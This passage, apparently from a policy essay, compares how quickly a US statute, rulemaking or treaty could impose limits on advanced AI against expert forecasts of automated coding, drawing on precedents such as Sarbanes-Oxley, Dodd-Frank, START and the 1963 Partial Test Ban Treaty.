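| Statute that sets the limit itself, at the TikTok law's pace | 10 to 11 months | November 2027 |
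| Statute at Sarbanes-Oxley's pace, then ordinary rulemaking | 20 to 32 months | September 2028 to September 2029 |
| Statute at Dodd-Frank's pace, then ordinary rulemaking | 34 to 46 months | November 2029 to November 2030 |
| The reader's own estimate | 4 to 6 years | 2031 to 2033 |

If Kokotajlo's median forecast of mid-2028 is right, only the first three routes are fast enough. Halstead puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent, so a law passed at Sarbanes-Oxley's pace would have a 40 per cent chance of taking effect first. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, even the slowest route is fast enough. The fast routes could still fail, because companies can reverse their decisions, courts can block a president's rule, and a president can ignore a statute.

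A crisis could speed up legislation. Another reader notes that Congress has passed emergency bills within days of their drafting, including after the attacks of September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. A third suggests writing the AI bill now, so it is ready when the next serious incident makes legislators willing to pass it. This is sensible, but the July attack on Hugging Face was already a serious incident and produced no federal law. If the plan relies on a worse incident, the damage from that incident must also be recoverable.

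Treaties can be slower still. The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks in 1982 and signed the treaty in 1991, but it did not take effect until 1994. A more hopeful example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which negotiators finished in less than two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. But diplomats had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and they reached agreement quickly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.
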